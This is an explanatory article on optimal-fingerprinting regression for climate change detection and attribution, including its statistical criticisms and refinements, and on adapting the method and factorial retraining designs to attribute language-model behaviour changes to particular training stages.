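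Researchers therefore reduce the number of dimensions before fitting. The older method keeps only the leading patterns of variability in the control runs, which are mostly large in scale. Allen and Tett had another reason for doing this, which is that climate models are likely to show too little variability on small spatial scales. Optimal weighting favours scales with low variability, so it would give these small scales too much weight and could produce a false detection.

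Allen and Stott (2003), in *Estimating signal amplitudes in optimal fingerprinting, part I*, recommend using one set of control data to choose the weights and an independent set to estimate the scaling factors' uncertainty intervals. The weights are larger for directions that happened to vary little in the data used to choose them, so reusing those data would make the scaling factors look more certain than they are.

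Finally, researchers check whether what remains after the fit looks like internal variability. If they kept k patterns and fitted m forcings, and the simulated noise is realistic, the smallest value of r² should follow a chi-squared distribution with k − m degrees of freedom. With 20 patterns and two forcings, it should be about 18 and exceed 29 less than 5% of the time. A value of 40 would suggest that the models simulate too little internal variability or that the regression lacks a forcing, while a value of 5 would suggest that the models simulate too much variability.

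This residual test is approximate because researchers estimate the noise from a limited control run. Allen and Stott adjust the distribution for this, but they note that the adjusted test still tends to pass too easily, so a narrow pass warrants caution. The adjustment would be exact only if variability in all the patterns rose and fell together from one long period of the simulation to another.

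When Allen and Tett applied the method to temperatures measured by weather balloons, they detected the influence of greenhouse gases with high confidence. The combined influence of sulphate aerosols and ozone depletion was less clear.

### Reading a scaling factor

Researchers consider a forcing detected when the whole confidence interval for its scaling factor lies above zero. If the interval also includes 1, the observed response is consistent with the simulated one, which is the usual statistical criterion for attribution. The intervals in the table are invented.

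| 95% interval | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| 0.7 to 1.3 | Detection, with a response of about the simulated size |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Detection, but the simulations exaggerate the response |
| −0.5 to 1.9 | No detection, and too uncertain to rule out the simulated response |
| −0.3 to 0.4 | No detection, and a response of the simulated size is unlikely |

A wide interval passes the second part of this criterion more easily than a narrow one. An interval from 0.1 to 3.5 includes 1, but it is also consistent with a response a tenth as large as the simulated one. Lucarini and Chekroun (2023), in *Theoretical tools for understanding the climate crisis from Hasselmann's program and beyond*, therefore call the procedure truly successful only when the intervals are not too wide.

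A low scaling factor doesn't necessarily mean that the forcing had little effect. As Allen and Stott point out, the climate model may have the wrong pattern, in which case the regression estimates the response along the wrong direction. An inaccurate pattern is less of a problem for detection, because it makes a real effect harder to find but is unlikely to produce a false one.

### When the fingerprints are noisy too

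The derivation above treats the fingerprints as known exactly, but an average of four simulations still contains a quarter of the noise variance of one. This noise biases the scaling factors towards zero. Suppose there is one forcing and its true fingerprint, after pre-whitening, has squared length s² over k patterns. The average of n simulations has an expected squared length of s² + k/n, because noise adds to the length. The noise doesn't add to the expected match with the observations, since it is independent of them. The estimate is therefore roughly

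β̂ ≈ β × s² / (s² + k/n)

With s² = 25 and k = 20, a true scaling factor of 1 is estimated at about 0.56 with one simulation, 0.83 with four and 0.98 with 40, so with few simulations a perfectly accurate climate model would seem to exaggerate the response.

Allen and Stott's solution is total least squares. In a plot of observed against simulated changes, ordinary least squares minimises the vertical distances between the points and the fitted line, as if only the observations contained noise. Total least squares minimises the perpendicular distances, which allows for noise in both. Li and Li (2025), in *Regularized Fingerprinting with Linearly Optimal Weight Matrix in Detection and Attribution*, write the quantity to minimise as

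(y − X̃β)ᵀC⁻¹(y − X̃β) / (1 + β₁²/n₁ + … + βₘ²/nₘ)

where X̃ contains the simulated averages and nᵢ is the number of runs for forcing i. The denominator is the noise variance to expect in each pre-whitened residual: 1 from the observations, plus the noise in each fingerprint multiplied by the square of its scaling factor. As the ensembles grow, the denominator approaches 1 and the method becomes generalised least squares again.

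Noise in the fingerprints most affects the upper limit of the interval for the ratio of observed to simulated response. In an example from Allen and Stott, the observed trend is 2 units, the average of four simulations is 1 unit, and a single realisation has a noise variance of 1. Standard regression gives a ratio of 2 and a probability of only about 0.6% that the ratio exceeds 4.5. But the true simulated response could well be 0.4 units rather than 1, which would make the ratio 5. Allowing for this uncertainty raises the probability to about 13%. If the true simulated response could be zero, the upper limit can be infinite.

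Allen and Stott did not consider the correction a substitute for more simulations. They thought three or four runs might be enough for a strong signal such as greenhouse warming, but a weak one such as the response to changes in the sun's output would probably need more.

### Forty years of warming

All these intervals depend on how much the climate varies without external forcing. Across recent climate models, the standard deviation of 40-year trends in unforced global temperature differs by up to a factor of ten. Sippel, Meinshausen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust detection of forced warming in the presence of potentially large climate variability*, tested how much this difference affects conclusions about the warming from 1980 to 2019.

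One study used a variant of fingerprinting. It trained a regression on simulations to estimate the global warming due to forcing from a map of temperatures, so the coefficients act as weights, like Hasselmann's. The training also penalised errors correlated with slow internal variability. The resulting weights are negative in parts of the eastern Pacific, the North Atlantic and the Southern Ocean, where slow natural swings are strong. If one of these swings warms the whole planet, the negative weights subtract much of its effect from the estimate.

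To test this, they trained the regression on the less variable climate models and applied it to the more variable ones. The standard deviation of unforced 40-year trends rose by 82% for plain global average temperature, from 0.098°C to 0.179°C, and by 43% for the weighted estimate, from 0.072°C to 0.104°C.

The observed global average rose by 0.76°C over the 40 years, and the best estimate of the forced part is 0.8°C. The forced part can be larger than the total because internal variability probably cooled the planet slightly over the period. To find the smallest share that forcing must have caused, Sippel and colleagues subtracted the largest plausible natural trend:

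minimum share = 1 − 1.65σ / T

Here T is the estimated trend, σ is the standard deviation of unforced trends, and 1.65 corresponds to 95% confidence in a one-sided test. The minimum share is 85% for the climate model with median variability and 56% for the most variable model, but a calculation from plain global temperature gives as little as 10%.

If internal variability were twice as large as the median model simulates, it could explain 30% instead of 15%, leaving at least about 70% for forcing. Doubling only the ten main patterns of slow variability leaves about 75%. Sippel and colleagues still detect forced warming even when they double the variability of the most variable model. For the median model, detection would fail only if variability were more than six times as large.

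This is strong evidence against the explanation that the models simulate too little variability. However, the penalty protects only against the kind of variability the researchers chose, and it might not help if all the models had the wrong spatial patterns. The shares also combine all external forcings, both human and natural, so concluding that humans caused most of the warming requires further evidence that natural forcings were small, including the slight decline in the sun's output over recent decades.

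### McKitrick's criticism

In August 2021 Ross McKitrick, who teaches econometrics, published a paper criticising the statistical basis of the method. He summarised it for general readers in *The IPCC's attribution methodology is fundamentally flawed*. His main objection concerns the Gauss–Markov theorem, which gives the conditions under which least squares is unbiased and has the smallest variance of any linear unbiased estimate. The errors must have equal variances and be uncorrelated, which pre-whitening is meant to achieve. Their expected value must also be zero for all values of the explanatory variables, which here are the fingerprints. McKitrick argues that Allen and Tett claimed the benefits of the theorem without mentioning the condition on the expected value, and that later researchers never tested it.

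This condition fails if the regression leaves out a forcing whose pattern resembles that of an included forcing. In the invented example with two hemispheres, leaving out aerosols would reduce the scaling factor for greenhouse gases from 1.0 to 0.68, with an interval of 0.55 to 0.81. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the model overestimates greenhouse warming.

McKitrick also argues that the residual test cannot validate a regression, because Allen and Tett never stated its null hypothesis mathematically or showed which errors it would detect. In the example, the test would detect the missing aerosols, since r² would be 6.4, above the 5% limit of 3.8 for one degree of freedom. But if the aerosol pattern were exactly −0.5 times the greenhouse pattern, the greenhouse factor would fall to about 0.5 and fully account for the aerosol effect, leaving no sign of the omission in the residuals.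 The test can detect an omitted cause only from the part of its pattern that the included fingerprints can't reproduce.

McKitrick also objects that the method is circular. The noise estimates come from climate models in which greenhouse gases have a large effect, so in his view they can't be used to fairly test the hypothesis that the gases have none.

The method survives much of this criticism if two conditions hold: the control simulation is independent of the observations, and the noise covariance estimated from it approaches the true one as the amount of data grows. The reason for the first is visible in the error of the estimate for any choice of weights W:

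β̂ − β = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWν

If the weights are independent of the real climate's noise ν, and the expected noise is zero for the given fingerprints, the expected error is zero even if the weights are poor. Independence is a reasonable assumption because a control simulation contains no information about the weather of the past century. If the covariance is wrong, the estimate is no longer optimal but remains unbiased under the ordinary conditions for regression. The confidence intervals also depend on the covariance, so they may be wrong. The residual test is valid only for checking whether the simulated noise agrees with the observed residuals.

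The circularity objection is also weaker than it looks, because the regression takes only the size and pattern of natural variability from a control run, in which greenhouse gases stay constant. The simulated variability may be wrong, but Sippel and colleagues' results suggest that the error would have to be enormous to overturn the detection of forced warming.

However, neither condition guarantees that the list of forcings is complete or that the fingerprints are right, so McKitrick's point about the expected value of the errors still holds. His point is a reason to repeat an analysis with different climate models and combinations of forcings. It doesn't show that the published results are wrong, and McKitrick accepts that the conclusions may have been correct. But he reports that regressions with nine climate models routinely failed tests of the condition, and that the greenhouse signal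 was no longer detectable after standard corrections. That analysis was in an earlier version of the paper, which the *Journal of Climate* rejected, and he left it out of the published version.

McKitrick also objects that total least squares overcorrects and biases the scaling factors upwards. Allen and Stott's own analysis gives some reason for caution. They note that if neither the simulations nor the observations contain a signal, total least squares can give any ratio, whereas ordinary least squares tends towards zero. More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Improved Optimal Fingerprinting Based on Estimating Equations*, handled noisy fingerprints differently and again found a human effect on global warming. Their method is still a regression on simulated fingerprints, so it doesn't settle the question of omitted forcings.

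### Better intervals from few control runs

Statisticians who work on the method have also found that its confidence intervals are often too narrow, because the usual calculations don't fully account for the uncertainty in the noise covariance. Suppose that every direction in the data has a true noise variance of 1, and that there are twice as many control samples as measurements. With many measurements, the estimated variances would still range from about 0.09 to 2.9 by chance. The regression would then give the directions that seem quietest more than 30 times the weight of those that seem noisiest, although all of them should be weighted equally.

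A common remedy is to add a constant λ to every estimated variance. Here, λ = 1 would reduce the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest from over 30 to less than 4. Until recently, researchers chose the constant to make the covariance matrix as accurate as possible. Li and Li (2025) instead choose the value that minimises the total variance of the scaling factors, which is what matters for attribution. They also derive a variance formula that accounts for the covariance being estimated. In their simulations, the resulting intervals contained the true value about as often as they should, and were substantially shorter than those from existing methods. Accounting for uncertainty more carefully can therefore give narrower intervals, because better weights reduce the uncertainty.

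These corrections still assume that simulated and real variability are equally large. If the simulations are noisier than the real climate, total least squares underestimates the noise in the fingerprints relative to the noise in the observations, and its correction is too small. *Adaptable Fingerprinting with Nonlinear Shrinkage for Climate Change Detection and Attribution* (Li and Li, 2026) instead estimates the ratio between simulated and real variance together with the scaling factors.

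In *Fingerprint Analysis*, published a month later, Li and Li allow the observations, the forced runs and the control runs to have different levels of variability. They also reduce how much they have to estimate by using the fact that a few large patterns, such as El Niño, account for much of the noise. They cite evidence that models tend to exaggerate variability at regional scales, whereas Sippel and colleagues guarded against models with too little variability. Both problems could occur, since a model may vary too much from one five-year period to the next in one region and too little over several decades globally.

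Li and Li's model adjusts only the overall size of the variability and assumes that simulations and observations share the same patterns, so it would not correct for a climate model that puts the variability in the wrong places. Applied to temperature records, it gives shorter intervals and changes the conclusions about detection or attribution in several regions. The treatment of noise seems to matter much more for regional results than for detecting global warming.

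## Using patterns of behaviour to separate training stages

A developer could adapt the climate regression to language models by replacing regional temperatures with behaviours. The observed change y would be the difference between two behaviour vectors, such as those of models A and B. A fingerprint would be the pattern of change expected from one stage, or from one change to a stage, and C would be the covariance of the run-to-run noise. This adaptation is not a published method, and the worked examples are invented.

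If the developer saved the checkpoints between stages, subtracting each behaviour vector from the next is enough to show when a behaviour changed. The regression is more useful for comparing two finished models whose training recipes differ in several ways, as A's and B's do, especially if repeated retraining at full size would cost too much.

### Where a fingerprint can come from

The most direct way to get a fingerprint is to train with one stage alone and measure what changes, but many stages don't work alone. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares five sequences of SFT, DPO and GRPO (a common RL method). Every sequence begins with SFT because the later stages and the test require the model to answer with an option number, which SFT teaches it to do. The stages before the last normally use balanced data so that they don't add preferences. In most cases the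 model then enters the last stage with no strong preference, so a preference that appears afterwards probably comes from that stage.

Measuring how a dataset changes a model's behaviour takes less compute when the model is small. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution, which describes how Claude should behave. For each of 49 values, they used DPO to train a separate model on 4,000 preference pairs that favoured that value. They also trained models on single values with SFT, and used four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters for both methods. They then tested how far each model followed each of the 66 values when it conflicted with another. Each trained model therefore yields a list of 66 changes, which is in effect a fingerprint of its dataset.

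With the same training method, these patterns were very similar in all four base models, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.94. A developer could therefore measure fingerprints in a small model, where training with many seeds is practical, and use them to explain a change in a larger one. The scaling factor would account for any difference in the overall size of the changes. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the changes. Some of the agreement may also come from values that rise whatever the model is trained on, which don't help distinguish one dataset from another.

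Liu and colleagues express an increase as a share of the remaining gap, so a score of 0.5 means that training closed half the distance to always following the value. These shares don't add up across stages, so a regression should use plain differences. In the case where they compared the two measures, the changes ranked in almost the same order under both.

A third option is to predict the fingerprint from the training data without training anything, but the predictions so far are much less accurate than measurements in a smaller model.

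### An example with three behaviours

Suppose a developer has changed the SFT conversations and the preference pairs, and has measured a fingerprint for each change. All figures are in percentage points.

| Behaviour | New SFT conversations | New preference pairs | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with false claims | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Praises bad business plans | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Uses emojis | 0 | 3 | 2 |

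We assume that the noise in each observed change is independent, with a standard deviation of 1 point, and that the fingerprints are exact. C is then the identity matrix, and generalised least squares reduces to ordinary least squares:

XᵀX = [40, 16; 16, 35]

Xᵀy = (58, 53)

β̂ = (1.03, 1.04)

The standard errors are √(35/1144) ≈ 0.17 for the SFT conversations and √(40/1144) ≈ 0.19 for the preference pairs, where 1144 is the determinant of XᵀX. The 95% intervals are 0.69 to 1.38 and 0.68 to 1.41 respectively. Both intervals lie above zero, so the developer has detected both changes. They also include 1, so each change had about the effect its fingerprint predicted. The SFT conversations account for about 6.2 points of the extra agreement and the preference pairs for 1.0. For praise, they contribute 2.1 and 5.2 points respectively.

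The fit leaves residuals of −0.2, 0.7 and −1.1 points. Their squares sum to 1.85, below the 5% limit of 3.8 for one degree of freedom, so the residuals look like noise.

But this check is weak with only three behaviours. Suppose the developer had also prolonged RL but forgotten to include this in the analysis, and that the extra RL added another 4 points of agreement without affecting the other two behaviours. The observed change would be (11, 8, 2). The scaling factor for the SFT conversations would rise to 1.71, and the analysis would attribute 10.3 points of agreement to them instead of 6.2. The sum of squared residuals would fall to 0.42, so the fit would look better than before. More behaviours would usually make such an omission easier to notice.

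The assumed noise is also optimistically low. If each behaviour had a standard deviation of 4 points between runs, the developer would need 32 runs of each recipe to reduce the noise in the observed change to 1 point. With noise of 4 points, the standard errors would be 0.70 and 0.75, and the developer would detect neither change.

Estimating C is harder still. The covariance matrix for 33 behaviours, the number in Bhatia and colleagues' study of stances, has 561 distinct entries, far too many to estimate from ten runs of one recipe. A developer would probably have to combine the behaviours into a few broader scores, pool the noise from several recipes, or add a constant to the variances as climate researchers do.

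### When two fingerprints overlap

Suppose instead that the preference pairs have the fingerprint (5, 3, 0), which is much closer to the SFT pattern of (6, 2, 0). The standard errors of the scaling factors rise to 0.73 and 0.79. If both changes had exactly the expected effect, the observed change would be (11, 5, 0) and both scaling factors would be 1, but their intervals would run from −0.4 to 2.4 and from −0.5 to 2.5. Because both intervals include 0, the developer could no longer say that either change had any effect.

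A small amount of noise can change the attribution. If noise lowers agreement by one point and raises praise by one, the observed change becomes (10, 6, 0). This is exactly twice the fingerprint of the preference pairs, so the regression attributes the whole change to them. If the noise is reversed, the observed change is (12, 4, 0), and the regression attributes it all to the SFT conversations. The two scaling factors sum to 2 in both cases, with a standard error of only 0.18, so the combined effect is still well determined.

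For independent noise of equal size σ, the standard error for a fingerprint x is

standard error = σ / (|x| × √(1 − c²))

where |x| is the length of the fingerprint and c is the cosine of the angle between the two fingerprints. The cosine is 1 if they have the same shape, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It is 0.43 for the original pair of fingerprints, which makes the standard errors about 11% larger than if they were perpendicular. For the second pair it is 0.98, and the standard errors are 4.6 times as large.

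Compensating for this overlap by adding runs would take about 17 times as many runs. Finding a behaviour that only one of the two changes affects is far more efficient. For example, if the preference pairs also raised emoji use by 3 points, giving the fingerprint (5, 3, 3), the standard errors would fall to 0.32 and 0.31 with no further runs.

### Do real stages leave different patterns?

The best behavioural evidence comes from the same models that Liu and colleagues trained on single values. The patterns from DPO and SFT correlated at 0.58 to 0.69, well below the correlations between models trained with the same method, so the training method seems to have its own effect on behaviour even when the intended value is the same. However, the DPO runs used public preference data and started from a model that had already been through SFT, whereas the SFT runs used synthetic data and started from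 the base model. Either could account for part of the gap. If the cosine between two fingerprints were 0.65, the overlap would enlarge the standard errors by only about a third.

Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, compared changes inside the models with run-to-run noise. They fine-tuned a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, using several seeds for each method. For each model, they listed the 10,000 pairs of internal features that were most strongly active together on a fixed set of texts. They defined the distance between two models as the share of distinct pairs across both lists that appear on only one.

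The SFT models were about 0.06 from the starting model but less than 0.04 from one another, so SFT clearly changed the model more than a new seed would. After the same number of steps, the DPO models were 0.032 to 0.036 from the starting model and 0.030 to 0.033 from one another. These ranges are too close to tell whether DPO changed the model more than a new seed would. A short RL stage had no effect distinguishable from noise.

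The four SFT models all moved further than the four DPO models. If the method made no difference, the chance of such a clean separation would be 1 in 35. But distance measures only the size of a change, so DPO might have produced a smaller version of the same pattern. DPO's learning rate (the size of the training steps) was also ten times smaller, which could explain the smaller change by itself.

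The regression could be unreliable if stages interact, even if their patterns are distinct, because it assumes that their effects add up. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) tracked unintended behaviours that Tülu 3, a family of open models, had learned from its SFT data. Later stages strengthened some of these behaviours and weakened others, and the researchers found no simple way to predict which would happen. The effect of DPO on a behaviour may therefore depend on how the model learned it. If so, a fingerprint measured after one version of SFT might not apply after another.

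### Similar weights and similar behaviour

An alternative to testing behaviour is to compare the changes in weights. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) does this for six training objectives. Every run started from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and drew its training data from one set of mathematics answers by a stronger model. To save memory, the runs used the common method of training only small matrices added to the original weights. The paper treats each resulting update as one long list of numbers.

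Plain SFT on all the answers, SFT on the correct answers only, and SFT with answers weighted by their reward gave nearly the same update, with cosines of about 0.97. The update from a form of GRPO applied to the same stored answers had a cosine of about 0.74 with these three. DPO's update was almost perpendicular to them, with a cosine of about 0.06.

This contrast probably exaggerates the effect of the DPO objective, because Nikolich and colleagues also trained DPO with a tenth of the learning rate and on about 1,800 pairs instead of 75,000 examples. In a separate test, a tenfold change in learning rate alone reduced the cosine between two updates to about 0.55. The other objectives produced similar updates partly because they were trained on the same answers. When GRPO trained on answers that the model generated itself, as RL stages usually do, its update had a cosine of only 0.025 with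 SFT's.

Two models can have very different weight updates and still behave alike. When the researchers trained twice on the same objective with different seeds, the cosine between the two updates was only 0.07 to 0.36, mostly because of the random starting values of the added matrices. A model with weights halfway between the two had almost no extra error, and the researchers regard the two as the same solution. An objective that weights each token by the probability the model already gives it produced an update whose cosine with the SFT update was about 0.57, but the two models' accuracy on a school mathematics test was statistically indistinguishable.

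Similar weights don't guarantee similar behaviour either. When two weight updates have a cosine similarity of 0.97, the part of one that is perpendicular to the other is still about a quarter of its length. A particular behaviour, such as agreeing with false claims, could depend mainly on that part, and tests of mathematics would not reveal it. The large differences between seeds would also complicate a regression on raw weight updates, so behaviour is the better basis for separating stages.

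### Predicting a pattern from the data

If developers could identify the fingerprint from the training data alone, they could skip the extra runs. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) defines a version of this task, which is to estimate how likely training is to produce unintended behaviours, given a starting model and a whole dataset. According to the paper, neither people nor leading language models can reliably spot the relevant signals by reading the data.

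The study that ranked Olmo 3's values at each checkpoint also tried to predict how those values would change. It represents every training example as a vector, which stands for the direction in which the example pushes the model, and tests three ways of obtaining it:

- **Activations** are the numbers inside the model as it processes a text. For DPO, the vector is the difference between the activations for the preferred and the rejected answer. For SFT, it is the difference between those for the training answer and the answer the model would have given by itself.
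- **Gradients** show how the activations would have to change to reduce the training error on the example.
- **Text embeddings** come from a separate model that turns texts with similar meanings into similar vectors. The method takes the same differences between answers as for activations.

Each value also gets a vector, based on sample answers that favour or oppose it. The predicted change in a value is the average dot product between its vector and the example vectors in the dataset. The researchers then checked whether the values with the highest predicted changes rose most.

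Most of the correlations were positive. Activations gave the most consistent results and worked better for DPO, while text embeddings worked better for SFT. For Olmo's DPO stage, Sun and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the changes predicted from activations and the actual changes. Activations also worked partly on a dataset of faulty code that made a model less safe in unrelated conversations. Text embeddings failed on this dataset, presumably because the requests looked like harmless programming questions.

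These predictions are seriously limited for the regression because they rank the values but don't give the size of any change. Even a positive prediction doesn't guarantee that the value will rise. The predictions also don't account for how good the preferred answers are compared with the model's own, which is why the method failed on the harmlessness pairs from HH-RLHF.

Much of the success may come from detecting changes in refusal alone. Olmo refused less after DPO, and Sun and colleagues think their method is probably just detecting that shift. Across the other models in the larger study, the share of refusals among a value's sample answers often accounted for the changes about as well as the predictions did. However, the predictions could often show whether refusals would rise or fall, which that share can't.

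This shared dimension would also make stages hard to separate. If one stage mainly raises caution and the next mainly lowers it, as SFT and DPO did in Olmo, their patterns of behavioural change are nearly opposite. Two large effects that cancel would then fit the data about as well as two small ones. Datasets with similar effects are also hard to separate. In the larger study, versions of a Llama model fine-tuned separately on three datasets of bad advice, about finance, medicine and sport, had similar value rankings. It would be very hard to identify which dataset had caused a change from a regression on those values.

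The remedy is to include behaviours outside this dimension. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how models choose between risky options, found no systematic effect of DPO or RL on the choices of Olmo 3 models. It suggests SFT was the main source of the differences between the conversational and reasoning versions. DPO changed Olmo's values considerably, so a vector that covers values and risky choices might separate SFT from DPO better than one that covers only values.

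Predictions are harder when they must distinguish many specific values. Liu and colleagues tested whether the similarity between two values, measured before training, predicts how far training on one affects the other. Comparing written descriptions of the values was almost useless, with a correlation of 0.05. The best methods, which used the model's activations while it applied the values, reached 0.45. This is far below the correlations of about 0.9 between fingerprints measured in different models, so training a small model is the better option for a developer with the budget for it.

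A regression can only divide measured changes among training stages, but predictions may help a developer decide what to measure. Before running DPO on Olmo's preference data, Bhalla and colleagues predicted which groups of internal features would become more or less active in a Llama model's answers. The predictions matched the actual changes closely across the whole dataset (R² = 0.9) and less closely for particular kinds of prompt (R² = 0.58). They also pointed to a change that, as Ai2 notes, few researchers would have thought to test. The data made Olmo more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

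## Retraining with a stage removed or replaced

Regression on behaviour patterns assumes that stages don't interact, and it is poor at separating stages with similar patterns. Retraining avoids both problems. The developer removes or replaces one stage, repeats the training with several seeds, and compares the results with models from the original recipe. These repeated runs are a counterfactual ensemble. The measured effect still depends on which recipes the developer trains, and the developer can easily alter other things by accident when changing a stage.

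### Simulations with a single forcing

Climate scientists run similar experiments in simulation. In an "only" experiment, one forcing, such as aerosol emissions, changes over time while the others stay at their early values. In an "all-but-one" experiment, every forcing except one changes, and researchers subtract the result from a simulation with all forcings. For training, "only" means adding one stage to the base model, and "all-but-one" means leaving one stage out. If causes don't interact, the two designs give the same answer. In the earlier example, adding SFT alone raised agreement with false claims by 4 points, but leaving it out of the full recipe lowered agreement by 18, and the 14-point difference is the interaction.

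*Probabilities of causation of climate changes* (2017) recommends all-but-one experiments because whether a forcing caused a change depends on what would have happened in the actual world without that forcing. The paper describes the additivity of forcings' effects on large-scale temperature as well established, though additivity appears not to hold for other variables.

Later work found an exception for temperature too. *The CESM2 Single-Forcing Large Ensemble and Comparison to CESM1* (Simpson, Rosenbloom and colleagues, 2023) compared two generations of an American climate model, using all-but-one experiments for the older CESM1 and "only" experiments for the newer CESM2. The estimated cooling from human aerosols by 2050 differed by about 0.4°C between the two. The experimental design, assumed emissions and model physics all differed, so any of these could have been responsible.

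To isolate the effect of the design, the researchers repeated the aerosol experiment in each model with the other model's design, using three runs each. In CESM2, the "only" design gave about 0.3°C more cooling by 2030–2050 than the all-but-one design, far more than chance would explain. In CESM1, the design made little difference. Much of the gap in CESM2 came from how much sunlight the Earth's surface reflected. When aerosols act alone, the planet keeps getting colder and its surface more reflective, but when greenhouse gases are also warming it, the surface stops brightening. Simpson and Rosenbloom (2022) have since enlarged CESM2's all-but-one ensemble to ten runs so that others can test for the same problem.

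Even two versions of the same climate model can differ in whether their forcings interact. Similarly, a developer can't assume that the effects of fine-tuning stages will be additive in a new model just because they were in an old one.

### Which recipes to train

Models A and B differ in their midtraining data, SFT conversations, preference pairs and length of RL. The developer can choose among several sets of recipes.

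| Design | Recipes | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Undo one change in B at a time | 5 | How would B behave without this change? |
| Add one change to A at a time | 5 | What would this change have done to A by itself? |
| Both of the above | 10 | Does the effect of a change depend on the others? |
| Every combination (full factorial) | 16 | How large are each effect and each interaction? |

An engineer who wants to repair B would naturally undo changes one at a time, but this misses both causes when either alone is enough to produce the behaviour. Adding changes to A one at a time would reveal both causes, but would miss a behaviour that needs two changes together. Ten recipes cover both cases, though they don't show which changes interact.

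The full factorial design uses runs efficiently because every run helps to estimate every effect. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 3 points. With 15 runs, the developer could train each of the five recipes in the first design three times, and each estimated effect would have a standard error of 2.4 points. With 16 runs, the developer could train each combination once. Each change's average effect would then be estimated by comparing eight models that have the change with eight that don't, giving a standard error of 1.5 points. Because this effect is averaged over all settings of the other changes, it may not match the effect of undoing the change in B. With one run per recipe, the developer also needs another source for estimating the noise between runs. If interactions among three or more changes are negligible, eight well-chosen recipes are enough to estimate the four average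 effects.

Branching from shared checkpoints reduces the cost of any of these designs. Training all 16 recipes separately from midtraining onwards takes 64 stage runs. If recipes share checkpoints until they diverge, the total falls to 30, with two runs of midtraining, four of SFT, eight of preference optimisation and 16 of RL. The proportional saving in money is larger still, because the earliest stage is shared by the most recipes and is usually the most expensive.

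However, branching gives each version of the midtraining data only one run. If one of these runs produces an agreeable model by chance, all eight models trained from it may also be agreeable, and the developer will attribute this to the data. Branching therefore works well for studying late stages, where both versions of a stage start from the same checkpoint, so its peculiarities largely cancel. To study an early stage, the developer needs several complete branches.

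### The error in an effect and in an interaction

An interaction is harder to measure than an effect because it combines more averages. Suppose the developer trains each of the four recipes in the SFT and preference-optimisation example three times, again with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The average of three runs then has a variance of 3²/3 = 3. An effect is the difference between two such averages, and the interaction combines all four:

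standard error of an effect = √(3 + 3) ≈ 2.4 points

standard error of the interaction = √(3 + 3 + 3 + 3) ≈ 3.5 points

| Contrast | Estimate | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference optimisation after SFT | 16 | 2.4 | 11.2 to 20.8 |
| Preference optimisation alone | 2 | 2.4 | −2.8 to 6.8 |
| Interaction | 14 | 3.5 | 7.2 to 20.8 |

The developer can conclude that preference optimisation raises agreement after SFT, and raises it more than it would without SFT. The developer still does not know whether it has any effect by itself. By the earlier formula for the number of runs, the developer would need about 48 runs per recipe for a 90% chance of detecting a 2-point effect.

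These intervals treat the standard deviation as known. If the developer estimates it from the same 12 runs, the interval for the interaction widens to 6–22 points. The calculation also assumes normally distributed noise, and three runs per recipe are too few to check that assumption or to rely on a permutation test instead.

Estimating an interaction as precisely as an effect takes twice as many runs per recipe. The number of runs needed rises quickly as the interaction gets smaller. A 90% chance of detecting an interaction of 7 points would take about eight runs per recipe, or 32 in all.

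The Shapley values of 11 points for SFT and 9 for preference optimisation are more precise, with a standard error of 1.7 points each, because both use all 12 runs. But their difference of 2 points has a standard error of 2.4, so an auditor could say that both stages contributed but not which contributed more.

In this example, the recipe with neither stage is the base model, so training it three times would mean pretraining three times. A developer with one base model can treat its score as fixed, which lowers the standard error of the interaction to 3.0 points, but the conclusion then applies only to that base model.

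### What to hold fixed

Removing a stage also reduces the amount of training, so a change in behaviour could come from the missing content or from the smaller number of steps. To separate these effects, a developer can replace the stage's data with an equal amount of neutral data. In *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested whether documents about desired conduct influence a model's later behaviour, and trained their control models on an equal number of tokens from unrelated documents.

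Replacing the removed data with neutral data also preserves the stage's length and its learning-rate schedule. The learning rate usually rises briefly at the start of a stage and then falls to near zero. If a developer removes a third of the SFT data and stops training when the rest runs out, the rate is still fairly high at the end, and the model's behaviour may not have settled. Compressing the schedule lets the rate fall fully, but the remaining examples then have different learning rates from before.

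The batch size, the order of the unchanged data and the software should also stay the same. A fair comparison is harder when the new data differ greatly from the old, because a learning rate chosen for one dataset may suit the other badly. The developer can tune the settings separately for each version, but the versions then differ in their settings as well as their data. For later stages, the developer must also choose between reusing the old data and collecting new data from the altered model, as described earlier.

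### Two base models and two instruction datasets

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, by Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, uses a factorial design to study cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from rational judgement. Fine-tuned models often show stronger biases than their base models, and the researchers wanted to know whether the instruction data create these biases or mostly bring out what is already in the base model.

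Itzhak and colleagues used two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and two instruction datasets. Tulu-2 consists of conversations with an assistant, and Flan covers more than 1,000 language tasks as single questions and answers. The original developers had fine-tuned OLMo on Tulu-2 and T5 on Flan. Itzhak and colleagues chose this pair because the original fine-tuned models had opposite biases. In one test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. They trained all four combinations of base model and dataset with three seeds each, giving 12 models.

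The tests covered 32 biases, 30 of them with 1,000 test cases each. Most compare a model's answer to a neutral prompt with its answer to a slightly altered one. In the test for anchoring bias, for example, the neutral prompt asks what share of some equipment a manager would allocate to a new procedure. The altered prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%. The model shows anchoring bias if it then chooses a higher share than it did for the neutral prompt. Scores range from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no systematic bias.

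The researchers then grouped the models' bias vectors by base model and again by instruction data, and checked which grouping fitted better. One of their measures was the silhouette score. For each model,

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

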